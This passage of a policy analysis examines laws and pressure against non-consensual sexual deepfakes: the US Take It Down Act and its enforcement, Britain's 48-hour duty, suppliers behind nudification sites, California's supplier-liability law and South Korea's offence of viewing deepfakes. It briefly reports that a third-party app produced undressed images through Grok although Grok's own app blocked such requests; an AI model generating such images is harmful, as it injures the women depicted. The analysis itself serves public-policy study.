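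The forms differed in more than legal exposure. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. In a trial run, X had asked for more information after a short copyright message, so the researchers wrote a longer one. X may also have had a better-staffed copyright team, but that would still fit the legal explanation, because a company has more reason to pay for staff where delay could cost it money. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li Qiwei, the lead author, said in an interview with Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

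The audit tested only X, in 2024. Its posts got about eight views each, and X may respond differently to a picture that is spreading quickly. The audit also compared X's voluntary policy with copyright law, which lets owners sue for damages. The new duty depends on a government agency choosing to act, which could be a weaker threat. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since May 2026, although X now has a reporting option named after the Act. Reporting similar test pictures through that option would be the most direct way to see whether the law has changed X's behaviour.

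### Prosecutions and warning letters

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed former partners and other women with calls, threats and fake sexual images, some of which showed a victim with male relatives. He also posted images of boys from his community to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. Strahler also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, which were crimes before the Act and probably account for most of the sentence, so it shows little about the Act's own penalties.

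Strahler continued to harass women after local police had charged and released him, so the threat of punishment didn't deter him much. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* that he also had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. If one company had refused his requests, he could have tried another, and only imprisoning him was likely to stop him.

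Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July review by the news site Court Watch, which identified three successful prosecutions, each of an offender who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do as much about isolated cases, such as a man who makes one picture of one classmate. That doubt seems reasonable, because federal prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose serious cases.

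The Justice Department has also used the Act's criminal part against websites. In June it seized domains that had published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. This treats the site's operator as a publisher, so prosecutors don't have to wait 48 hours after a removal request.

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters reminding 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore a removal request or provide no way to make one.

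The deadline affected what platforms offered. The news site Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report fake nudes on all but Apple's App Store. Roblox told Indicator that its new tool would launch on the day of the deadline. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, although the Act also protects people without one. A form is also weak evidence that a platform removes images, since X had one in 2024 and ignored all 25 reports.

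On 20 May the FTC warned 12 nudification sites that they seemed to be breaking the law. In the letter, which it has published as a template, the FTC (2026) accuses each site of failing to provide a removal process and asks for a reply within 48 hours. The Act is poorly suited to such sites. A site that makes a fake nude and delivers it privately to one customer may not be a forum or a publisher. Even if it is, it could comply by adding a removal form and keep making fake nudes of women, few of whom would learn that there was a picture to report.

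No FTC case against a platform under the Act seems to have become public by early December 2026. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (August 2026), a law firm's selection of federal cases, includes a children's privacy settlement with a social media company but no case under the Act. In September the FTC was still explaining how to report a platform, and it planned a December event to teach librarians about the Act. Six months is a short time for a federal agency to bring a case, and the privacy case had begun in 2024. The lack of public cases could mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are under way, or that enforcement isn't a priority.

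Removal figures would help distinguish between these explanations, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish any. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked platforms in May to add the figures to their transparency reports. To make sense of the number of requests, researchers would also need to know how many pictures came down within 48 hours, how many requests platforms rejected, and how many removals they later reversed.

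### False reports and lawful pictures

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that non-consensual images do serious harm. One worry is that people will use false requests to remove pictures they dislike, since the Act requires a signature but no proof of identity and sets no penalty for lying. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

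X's response to the copyright reports in the audit supports this worry. Each of the 25 successful requests was made in the name of a woman who didn't exist and gave a randomly chosen address. Removing images that quickly would help a real victim, but it would also have helped someone making a false claim.

A supporter could reply that stricter checks would deter many victims, who may not want to send identification to the company hosting their nude pictures. The Act also gives platforms some grounds to reject bad requests. It covers only intimate images, so a politician can't use it to remove an unflattering cartoon, and a request must include any relevant information about the lack of consent.

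Platforms might not use that room. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the law encourages them to "shoot first, ask questions never". Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 2 per cent chance of being valid. If the FTC caught every violation, leaving the picture up would cost the platform an average of about $1,060 in penalties. If it caught one in 100, the average would be about $11, which is still more than most posts earn. Deleting the picture costs almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

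Pfefferkorn expects mistaken removals to affect mainly sex workers who publish their own pictures, transgender people and political speech that the government dislikes. The Act protects platforms that remove images in good faith only when the facts make the unlawful publication apparent. But even without that protection, someone whose lawful picture is removed could rarely win a lawsuit, because platforms' terms usually let them remove what they like. A better defence of the Act is that wrongly removing a lawful nude usually does less harm than leaving up an abusive one. This is plausible for a single picture, but less so for a sex worker who loses her income because a hostile stranger reports everything she posts.

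Copyright law gives the uploader a counter-notice, a formal objection that can lead the platform to restore the material. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent. Copying the copyright procedure would be a bad solution because it could let an abuser put the picture back and learn more about his victim. In the audit, X sent each suspended account the full copyright complaint, and X's policy is to include the complainant's name and street address. A safer appeal would keep the picture offline during a review and hide the victim's details. The Act allows platforms to offer such an appeal but doesn't require it.

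Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with little risk for companies close to the administration, particularly X. The FTC did include X in its May letters, but it has not brought a case against any platform, so it is too early to tell whether enforcement is uneven.

### Encrypted messages

The Act has no exception for end-to-end encrypted messages, which no one but the sender and recipients can read, not even the company that carries them. Critics fear that the duty to remove copies will push messaging services to weaken encryption or scan pictures on users' phones.

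The wording supports a narrower reading. A service doesn't have to act until it receives a request that helps it find the picture, and a recipient could include the picture in the report. The service could then close the sender's account, or delete the message if its software allows that. It could argue that a copy it can't see isn't a "known" copy, and that breaking encryption for every user isn't a "reasonable" effort. The FTC's guidance confirms that the Act can cover messaging services but doesn't explain how an encrypted one should comply, so a cautious company might do more than the law requires.

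This reading protects private conversations but leaves many victims without help. Indicator points out that many fake nudes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages. A woman outside the group can't see the picture or identify it in a removal request. Even if a member tells her about it, the evidence may disappear before she can act.

### Britain's stronger version

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a similar 48-hour duty to the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes how the British law goes further. It covers search engines as well as services where users share content. A minister can name "trusted flaggers" to report images, which would help platforms judge whether a request is genuine. The minister can also create a register of intimate images, and require services to remove any image on it and keep users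 from seeing it again.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must remove an image | Public platforms for users' content, including messaging | Services where users share content, and search engines |
| Deadline after a report | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Preventing new uploads | The FTC suggests it | A minister can require it through the register |
| Main threat | Up to $53,088 per violation | Regulatory fines, and prosecution for defying Ofcom |

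The register would relieve victims of some repeat reporting, since one entry could protect a woman on many services. But a lawful picture entered by mistake could disappear from all of them. The risk of this depends on who checks the entries and whether the person who posted a picture can challenge one. A register based on hashes would also miss a newly generated picture of the same woman.

Osborne Clarke describes the law as creating personal criminal liability. If Ofcom issues a formal decision that requires action on intimate images, the person who receives it commits a crime by failing to comply. An executive is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted over one report that a moderator missed. The threat of prosecution matters mainly for a company that has lost its argument with Ofcom and still refuses to act. It could then be more effective than a fine, which shareholders pay and a rich owner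 might accept as a cost of doing business.

### What removal can repair

The 48 hours begin when the victim reports the picture, and by then many people may have seen it. Suppose a picture gets 1,000 views on its first day and half as many on each later day, for 2,000 in all. If the victim reports it after two days and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the picture will already have had 1,875 views, and removal will prevent only about 6 per cent of the total. Removing it immediately after the report would prevent 25 per cent.

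These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what researchers at Indiana University and elsewhere found in *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025). They used a European database to measure delays on five large platforms, then simulated how illegal content spreads. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the content, while removal after the longer delays they had measured, sometimes weeks or months, did little to stop its spread. A 48-hour limit improves on those delays but is still slow for a picture that spreads in an afternoon. The Act also requires removal "as soon as possible", and a regulator could enforce those words against a platform that always waits until the last hour.

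Removal is also worth more than view counts suggest. Techdirt reports that many victims fear that an employer or a new partner will search for their name and find the picture years later. One view by a future employer could matter more than a hundred by strangers, and removal can still prevent it long after most people have seen the picture. Britain's inclusion of search engines is valuable for this reason. In the United States, Google lets people ask it to remove fake nudes from search results, but a search engine is probably not mainly a "forum for user-generated content," so the Act may not require Google to do this.

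Removal can't delete copies that viewers have saved, or make classmates forget what they saw. It also leaves the victim to search for pictures of her own abuse, report them and check whether they have returned. Generative AI makes this worse, because someone can replace a deleted picture with 20 new ones in a few minutes, none of them an identical copy. A deployer that refused to make the pictures would spare her that work.

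The duty to remove images is weakest against sites that attract abusers and have no reputation to protect. Strahler had several accounts on Motherless, a Netherlands-based pornography site, and posted pictures of his victims there. Dutch authorities took the site offline in May 2026, after a CNN investigation. If a site's operator ignores removal requests, putting pressure on its web host may help victims more than filing another request.

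## Payment firms, hosts and app stores behind nudification sites

The owner of a nudification site can hide abroad and ignore removal requests, but he still needs a web host, a way to take payments and a way to find customers. The companies that provide these services have known addresses and plenty of money, and any of them can drop him as a customer. How much that helps depends on how easily the site can find other providers or its users can find other sites.

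### A small trade with large suppliers

In 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator, reviewed 85 nudification websites by hand and added traffic data from outside firms. The sites' source code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Users could sign in to 53 of the 85 sites with a Google account. Some sites took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

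The sites sell subscriptions, or coins that customers exchange for pictures. The two researchers estimated the sites' revenue at up to about $36m a year, a rough figure because outsiders can see visits but not sales. Even $36m is trivial to Amazon or Google, so they would lose almost nothing by dropping these customers, but they also have little financial incentive to look for them.

Customers often arrive through other websites. Indicator found that the most popular services rely more on referrals from adult sites and repeat business than on social media advertising. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes programmes that pay people a share of revenue for sending customers. One service claimed that its partners had earned $2.6m this way, but Graphika couldn't verify the figure. Customers can also find these services through search engines. 404 Media reports that researchers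 who searched for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing found at least one such tool in the first 20 results every time.

Much of the trade also runs through phone apps. The non-profit Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms, including "face swap", and tested the top ten results on pictures of women who don't exist. Its April 2026 report, *Dangerous by Design*, found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress the woman or put her in very little clothing. The stores also carried advertisements for some of these apps.

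An analytics firm put the apps' lifetime totals at 483 million downloads and $122m in revenue, or about 25 cents a download. Those totals include people who only wanted to swap faces with a friend, so they are a poor measure of how many fake nudes the apps produced. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a later figure of $3.9 billion, but that appears to count Grok, whose subscribers mostly pay for other things.

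One of the apps ran on Grok. Grok's own app blocked requests to undress the women in the test pictures, but this one produced the images. Its developer in Tokyo said he had "no idea" that Grok could do this, then tightened the settings and kept using it. A model developer's safeguards on its own service evidently don't always apply to other services that use its model.

### San Francisco sues the operators

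Punishing prompters leaves the tool in place. Fortune (2024) reported that a Spanish juvenile court had sentenced 15 schoolboys to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, while the app they used was still online. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudification websites.

San Francisco City Attorney Chiu's office didn't know who owned many of the nudification sites it sued over. *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* (Pena, 2025) reports that investigators traced operators through search and payment companies. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed in May 2025 to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. By February 2026, a second defendant had settled and Chiu expected to win by default against at least three more, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*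 (Mantzarlis, 2026). Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California".

Briver's penalty was legal liability, but the closures also depended on companies that nobody had sued. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits some domain registrars and registries, which sell and maintain web addresses, with helping to take sites down. Riana Pfefferkorn told reporters in 2024 that if foreign operators never came to court, default orders could reach their registrars, hosts and payment firms.

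The effect on demand is hard to see. Ten leading sites that Indicator tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. Chiu announced ten of his closures in the middle of that period. Some visitors may have moved to these sites from the closed ones, or the market may have been growing.

### CrushAI, MrDeepfakes and Civitai

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a group of apps called CrushAI, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. No court had found Meta liable for the advertisements, but journalists had reported on thousands of them that January, so bad publicity is the most likely reason for the suit.

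Advertisements for nudification tools kept appearing on Meta's platforms after it sued one advertiser. Between 10 September and early December 2025, Indicator found at least 9,156 of them, for 11 tools. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported a year later that many advertisements still promoted such apps, and that Meta had missed 332 containing CSAM. The lawsuit shows other advertisers that Meta might sue them too, but those who can open a new account under a new name have little to fear from that.

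MrDeepfakes was the largest site for sharing and commissioning deepfake pornography, mostly of famous women. It closed in May 2025, with a notice that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that the loss of data made it impossible to continue. The notice didn't name the provider or give its reasons. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, so the provider may have feared future liability, but Trump hadn't yet signed the Act and its duties for platforms were a year away. A contract dispute would explain the withdrawal equally well. Whatever the reason, the closure is good evidence that losing one provider can shut down a large site, particularly one without backups.

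The motive is clearer with Civitai, a website where adapters share modified image models. It tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from payment firms, but its card processor still left the next month. Civitai then banned models built to imitate real people, citing payment firms' demands as well as new laws. So commercial pressure affected pseudonymous adapters whom no victim could have sued. But by July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site.

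### California's 30-day notice

California has turned some of this pressure into law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, a person shown in a sexual deepfake can sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its creation and disclosure. Chiu's office sponsored the bill. According to an analysis for the Legislature, it extends liability beyond the sites' operators because they are often anonymous, overseas or judgment-proof.

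It's difficult to prove what a hosting company knew, so the law allows the person depicted, or a public prosecutor, to send a supplier evidence that it is keeping a deepfake pornography service running. The notice must name the service, describe what the supplier does for it and include contact details. If the evidence is sufficient and the supplier hasn't taken all necessary steps to withdraw within 30 days, a court will presume that it broke the law. A judge can extend the deadline so that police can finish an investigation.

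A victim can claim her losses or choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She can also seek punitive damages and any profit the defendant made from the image. A prosecutor can collect $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed.

The presumption covers only suppliers to services whose "primary purpose" is making sexual deepfakes. That includes the websites Chiu sued, but may not include a photo editor that can also remove a woman's clothing. For such an app, a plaintiff would have to prove that the supplier knew or was reckless. She would also have to show that somebody made the picture available to the public, which she would not have to show if a dedicated service had made it. Operators therefore have good reason to describe their products as face-swapping apps.

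The law doesn't apply to anything that section 230 protects, and it exempts internet providers that only carry traffic. These limits matter a great deal to app stores. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) notes that courts have often protected the stores as distributors of other companies' apps. But taking a share of each payment is harder to describe as publishing. In 2022 a federal judge in San José accepted that distinction in lawsuits over casino-style games and let the payment claims against Apple, Google and Meta continue.

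In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the new law in a letter ordering xAI to stop making and distributing sexual deepfakes (CalMatters, 2026). He treated xAI as the maker of the images. Chiu made the first prominent use of the rule on suppliers on 16 July, when he wrote to Apple and Google about 13 apps, most of them advertised for face-swapping. According to TechSpot, he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and end their payment arrangements, and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

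Apple told 9to5Mac that it had removed three of the eight apps named in its letter and was in contact with the developers of four others. Google said only that it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudification features, according to Malwarebytes. No lawsuit against either company under the law seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Both companies already banned nudification apps and had removed dozens after researchers complained in January, so the letters may not be the only reason Apple acted. The size of the possible penalty is also unclear, because the law doesn't define a violation. The penalty for 13 apps would be $325,000, a small sum for Apple, if each app counts as one violation, but 10,000 purchases would bring a penalty of $250m if each purchase counts.

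In October Apple made its ban explicit. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that developers must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Developers who hide such a feature until after Apple's review can lose their accounts. About two weeks later, *Wired* reported a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Two weeks is too short to judge a new rule, but with that many apps, checking them one complaint at a time probably won't keep up.

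### What Britain learned from blocking pirate sites

Nobody seems to have measured how the number of fake nudes changes when a nudification site loses a supplier. The closest good evidence concerns film piracy. British courts ordered internet providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The orders made the sites harder to reach but did not shut them down.

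Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016), in *Website Blocking Revisited*, studied the 2014 blocks by comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. Anything that affected everybody, such as more film-watching at Christmas, should appear in both groups, so an extra change among the heavy users probably came from the blocks. They followed 58,809 British internet users from three months before the blocks to three months after.

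| Blocks | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate Bay, 2012 | No significant fall overall | No significant rise |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Significant fall | Visits to subscription services up 12% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 22% among affected users, 16% among all users | Visits to subscription services up 6%; views on free legal services up 10% |

Visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90 per cent, and ISPreview reports that use of unblocked pirate sites didn't rise. If that fall cut affected users' total piracy by 22 per cent, the blocked sites had supplied only about a quarter of it. Most of the lost visits didn't move to other sites, but the three-quarters of piracy that already took place elsewhere continued.

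Blocking many sites probably worked better because it made finding another one harder. Suppose there are 20 equally visible sites. If a court blocks only the one a man uses, the next one he tries will work. If it blocks 18, including his, he will need nearly seven tries on average to find one of the two that remain. *Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) found evidence for this explanation across the three rounds, as users had to spend more time searching and learning how unfamiliar sites worked.

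The film industry's trade association gives money to the research centre behind the 2016 paper, though without conditions. A bigger reason for caution is that pirates could switch to Netflix, while there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. Any extra effort also adds up for pirates because they return week after week, whereas a boy who wants one picture has to succeed only once.

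### Where the users go

The British results suggest that suppliers should act against many sites at once. A payment network or search engine can do that much more easily than a city attorney who has to find each owner. But nudification sites can respond in ways that users of pirate sites seldom saw in 2014. A site that loses its address can buy another the same day and email it to its customers. Repeat customers and paid referrers make this easier. Nudification services also operate on Telegram, where users don't need a search engine or a web address.

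Someone who runs a model on a home computer needs no payment firm or host. KQED reported that Chiu's complaint acknowledges that older open-weight models and versions trained on pornography still circulate after developers add safeguards to new releases. The last company that could interfere is the one that offers the download, and the move from Civitai to Hugging Face shows how quickly users find another site.

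Determined offenders such as Strahler, the Ohio man with more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, will take these routes. A 14-year-old who sees an advertisement and is briefly curious may well give up if the app is gone, the search results are empty and his card doesn't work. Pressure on suppliers probably prevents more harm by casual users than by determined offenders, and casual users may account for many of the cases in schools.

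### Lawful customers

A payment firm that fears liability may drop lawful businesses too. Suppose a small adult site brings the firm $500 a year in fees. Dropping the site makes financial sense if the chance of a $25,000 penalty that year is above 2 per cent. The site could lose its income without a hearing even if it has every performer's written consent. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games after campaigners pressured payment firms, although most of the games were legal.

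Supporters of California's law can reply that payment firms already make these choices privately, and that the law gives them narrower grounds. It requires evidence about a named service, covers only services made for sexual deepfakes and accepts the written consent of the person shown. But a supplier has no duty to tell its customer about the complaint, and the law does not penalise it for cutting off the wrong customer.

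Officials also have to be careful how they apply pressure. In 2015 a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to abandon Backpage, a classified advertising site. Some of Backpage's sex advertisements were illegal, but the court held that a public official can't use threats to shut off a site's lawful speech. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general asked payment platforms how they cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes, and NAAG, their national association, emphasised that they respected the First Amendment. Chiu's letters are easier to defend than the sheriff's because they name particular apps and rely on a statute, whereas a general request to stop serving "AI pornography" would be no easier to defend than the sheriff's letters.

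The danger to lawful sites is greatest with the card networks, because a site that loses Visa and Mastercard has few other ways to charge its customers, while one that loses its web host can usually rent another server. Because there are so few card networks, they are also effective against nudification sites. The law could reduce the harm from mistakes by requiring a payment firm to notify the merchant and, before the 30 days run out, give it a week to produce consent records, which most nudification sites would not have.

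## South Korea's offence of watching or keeping sexual deepfakes

Since October 2024, it has been a crime in South Korea to watch or keep a sexual deepfake of an adult who didn't consent to it. The law applies to people who already have a nudification site's pictures, while cutting off the site's suppliers does not affect them. In the holiday-photo example, the man's colleagues in the group chat would commit an offence under this law if they opened the picture knowing what it was.

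### The Telegram rooms and the amendment

Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the crisis to 19 August 2024, when a series of cases at universities came to light. Cases among school pupils soon followed. The Korea Herald reported that members of Telegram chat rooms had been sharing fake sexual images of people they knew. Unconfirmed lists of affected schools spread online. According to ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation*, many frightened girls and women took their photos off social media.

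Two years earlier, Jo and Jang had described in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women’s Sexual Exploitation ‘Deepfake’ Viewers Cannot Be Punished* how the law did not punish people who watched sexual deepfakes. The National Assembly closed that gap on 26 September 2024. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches a sexual deepfake now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*. The maximum prison sentence for making or distributing one rose from five years to seven.

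Under the amendment, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker of a deepfake intended to distribute it. Previously, a man who made fakes of a colleague for himself could escape punishment. Under the American Take It Down Act, by contrast, the same man commits no crime until he publishes the fakes or threatens to.

Fakes of people under 19 can fall under an older law on child abuse material, which sets a minimum of one year in prison for knowingly watching or keeping it. Many of the victims in 2024 were school pupils, so classmates who watched or kept the fakes may face this harsher law.

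### What the viewer has to know

The new offence has no explicit knowledge requirement. A parliamentary committee had added the word "knowingly", but the full Assembly removed it after critics warned that offenders would claim ignorance. The deletion probably changed little, because Korean criminal law generally requires intent. The Supreme Court treats possession as beginning when someone keeps a file knowing that it is a sexual deepfake (대법원, 2026). As in Germany, knowingly accepting the risk can be enough for intent.

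The defendant in that case had saved 195 fakes between 2019 and 2020, including one he made of a woman in his university department. Investigators seized them in December 2024, two months after the offence took effect. A lower court acquitted him of possessing them because he had done nothing new with the files since the law changed. In April 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that decision, holding that possession continues for as long as someone keeps control of a file. A court could therefore punish him for the two months after the law changed, but not for the years before. In effect, people who already had such files needed to delete them within 20 days of the Assembly's vote to avoid liability.

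### Reports, arrests and offences

Police began a special crackdown on 28 August 2024. By 25 September they had received 812 reports of deepfake sex crimes that year, 367 of them since the crackdown began, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). Reports rose about sevenfold, from fewer than two a day to nearly 13. Much of the increase probably came from victims who had just discovered older pictures or who now expected the police to act, rather than from a sudden rise in offending.

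Arrests also rose, from 267 between January and August 2024 to 963 in the seven months of the crackdown, according to 설's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. That is about four times as many a month, but the increase reflects police effort at least as much as crime.

Police could already go undercover to investigate sex crimes against children. In November 2024 the Assembly extended this power to cases with adult victims, by 272 votes out of 273 (*Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted*, 2024), and the change took effect in June 2025. 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, reports that police ran 879 undercover investigations into online sex crimes of all kinds in the year to October 2026, up 243 per cent, and arrested 877 people through them.

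Recorded deepfake cases fell by 27 per cent in 2026, although so much more policing might have been expected to keep them rising. The number of deepfake sex videos sent to the media regulator for review rose, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The table combines these figures with a 2024 count from The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) and a teenage share for 2025 from Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

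| Year | Deepfake cases, January to October | Teenagers among suspects | Videos sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 964 (to 25 October) | 80% (to September) | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 1,603 | about 62% (year to October) | 15,808 |
| 2026 | 1,176 | 59% (year to October) | 17,378 (to August) |

The police counts aren't exact. 김 also gives 1,168 cases for a period that starts six weeks earlier than the one with 1,176, and the two counts can't both be right if they use the same definition. But this discrepancy is too small to explain the fall.

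If the pace up to August continues, the regulator will receive about 26,000 videos in 2026, more than in 2024. That doesn't necessarily contradict the police, because the regulator counts videos, and one foreign site could hold thousands of fakes of famous singers. Fewer pupils may be making fakes of classmates while more videos circulate overall. The falling share of teenagers fits this explanation, but it would also fall if the police spent more time on adult sellers and website operators, as they did in 2026.

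Police attribute the fall to tougher punishment and the government's wider response. They may be right, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall came from punishing viewers. Within about a year, the Assembly had also raised the penalties for makers and extended undercover work, and Telegram had begun answering Korean police requests. Public attention had also faded, which may have reduced reporting. A researcher could learn more by comparing visits to deepfake sites from South Korea and Japan before and after the offence took effect on 16 October 2024.

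None of these totals separates people accused only of watching or keeping a fake from those who made or shared one. Police arrested 112 men for buying fakes from a seller who advertised on social media, but these men had sent him photos of their victims and asked for the fakes, so they were closer to prompters than to viewers. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes a Seoul officer accused of making more than 400 fakes. Investigators found about 2,600 in the officer's possession. In that case, the possession charge adds to a more serious one. The new offence may mostly have given prosecutors an extra charge against people they would have caught anyway.

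### Should viewers be liable?

The best argument for the offence is that each viewer adds to the harm. A woman has to face every classmate who has seen a fake nude of her. Many men in the Telegram rooms presumably posted pictures to get a reaction from the others, so they would have less reason to post if fewer people were willing to look.

The offence also gives people a reason to delete their own copies, which takedown rules don't reach.

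The claim that punishing viewers reduces supply is weaker for sexual deepfakes than for photographs of real abuse. Those photographs are risky to produce, so a smaller market may mean fewer people produce them. A fake nude costs almost nothing to make, and some men make them only for themselves. Losing the audience would do more to stop those who make fakes to impress friends or earn money.

Catching viewers is also difficult without intruding on private life. Opening a picture leaves little trace except on the viewer's phone and in the platform's records. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, reports that foreign messaging services and platforms answered only 58 per cent of 26,697 police requests for data. Undercover officers can see who is in a chat room, but they have to deceive people in private groups to do it. This is still far less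 intrusive than scanning everybody's messages, but catching most viewers would require much more intrusive methods.

Many of the people caught by the offence would be children. Of the 963 people arrested in the first crackdown, 669 were teenagers, and 72 of them were too young to prosecute, according to Asia Economy's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. In July 2026, police referred eight boys from one middle school for making and sharing fakes of ten girls. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports that four of the boys were under 14 and went to the juvenile court. An offence of viewing also extends to any pupil who only opens the file, even one who didn't ask for it.

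Cho Seung-no, a Seoul cybercrime investigator, told a forum in August that many young suspects treated the fakes as entertainment and didn't realise they were committing a serious offence. The threat of three years in prison can't deter young people who don't know about it. School lessons might help, but they would work better if pupils also believed the police enforced the law.

Someone who finds a realistic deepfake video of a stranger on a pornography site may believe that she is an actress who agreed to it. He is protected because prosecutors must prove knowledge. As fakes improve, this requirement will also mean that the offence mainly applies to people who recognise the victim. That may be acceptable, since she probably suffers most when people she knows watch the video.

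The offence may also discourage viewers from reporting pictures. They are often the only witnesses in a private group, and a member who tells the victim about a picture now admits to having seen it. The journalist Won Eun-ji helped to catch the main offender in a case at Seoul National University by posing as a man on Telegram for about two years. A Korean court could excuse such conduct as justified, but a frightened 15-year-old probably won't know this. The Assembly could reduce the problem by protecting anyone who promptly reports a picture and deletes it.

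### When record companies pursued individual users

Copyright owners have tried something similar on a much larger scale. American record companies began suing people who shared music online in September 2003 and sued about 35,000 over the next five years. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars.

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked more than 2,000 people on file-sharing networks as record companies announced and filed their first suits. Sharing fell, and people who offered many songs responded differently from those who offered few, plausibly because the industry had said it would target the heaviest sharers. But plenty of music was still available. One person's copy can supply thousands of others, so even a large fall in the number of sharers may barely affect what a downloader can find.

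France tried smaller penalties with a higher chance of detection. Contractors for copyright owners monitored file-sharing networks and passed internet addresses to an agency called Hadopi, which began sending warnings in October 2010. The first detection brought an email. A second within six months brought another email and a registered letter. After a third within a year, the agency could refer the case to a court, which could impose a fine of up to €1,500 and, until 2013, cut off the subscriber's internet access for up to a month.

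The early evidence was encouraging. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. French song sales were 22.5 per cent higher than expected from the comparison, and album sales were 25 per cent higher. The increase was larger for heavily pirated genres such as rap, as we would expect if the law caused it.

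However, the rise began in spring 2009, when the law was in the news, a year and a half before anyone received a warning. So the study is evidence that expecting enforcement can change behaviour, at least for a while, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the warnings themselves. Part of the gap could also be due to something else that lifted French iTunes sales that spring, such as the spread of the iPhone.

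Later work was less favourable. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, surveyed French internet users after the warnings had begun and found no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and the alternatives tended to move from monitored networks to sources Hadopi didn't watch. Some respondents may have lied about illegal behaviour, but the survey measures piracy more directly than iTunes sales do.

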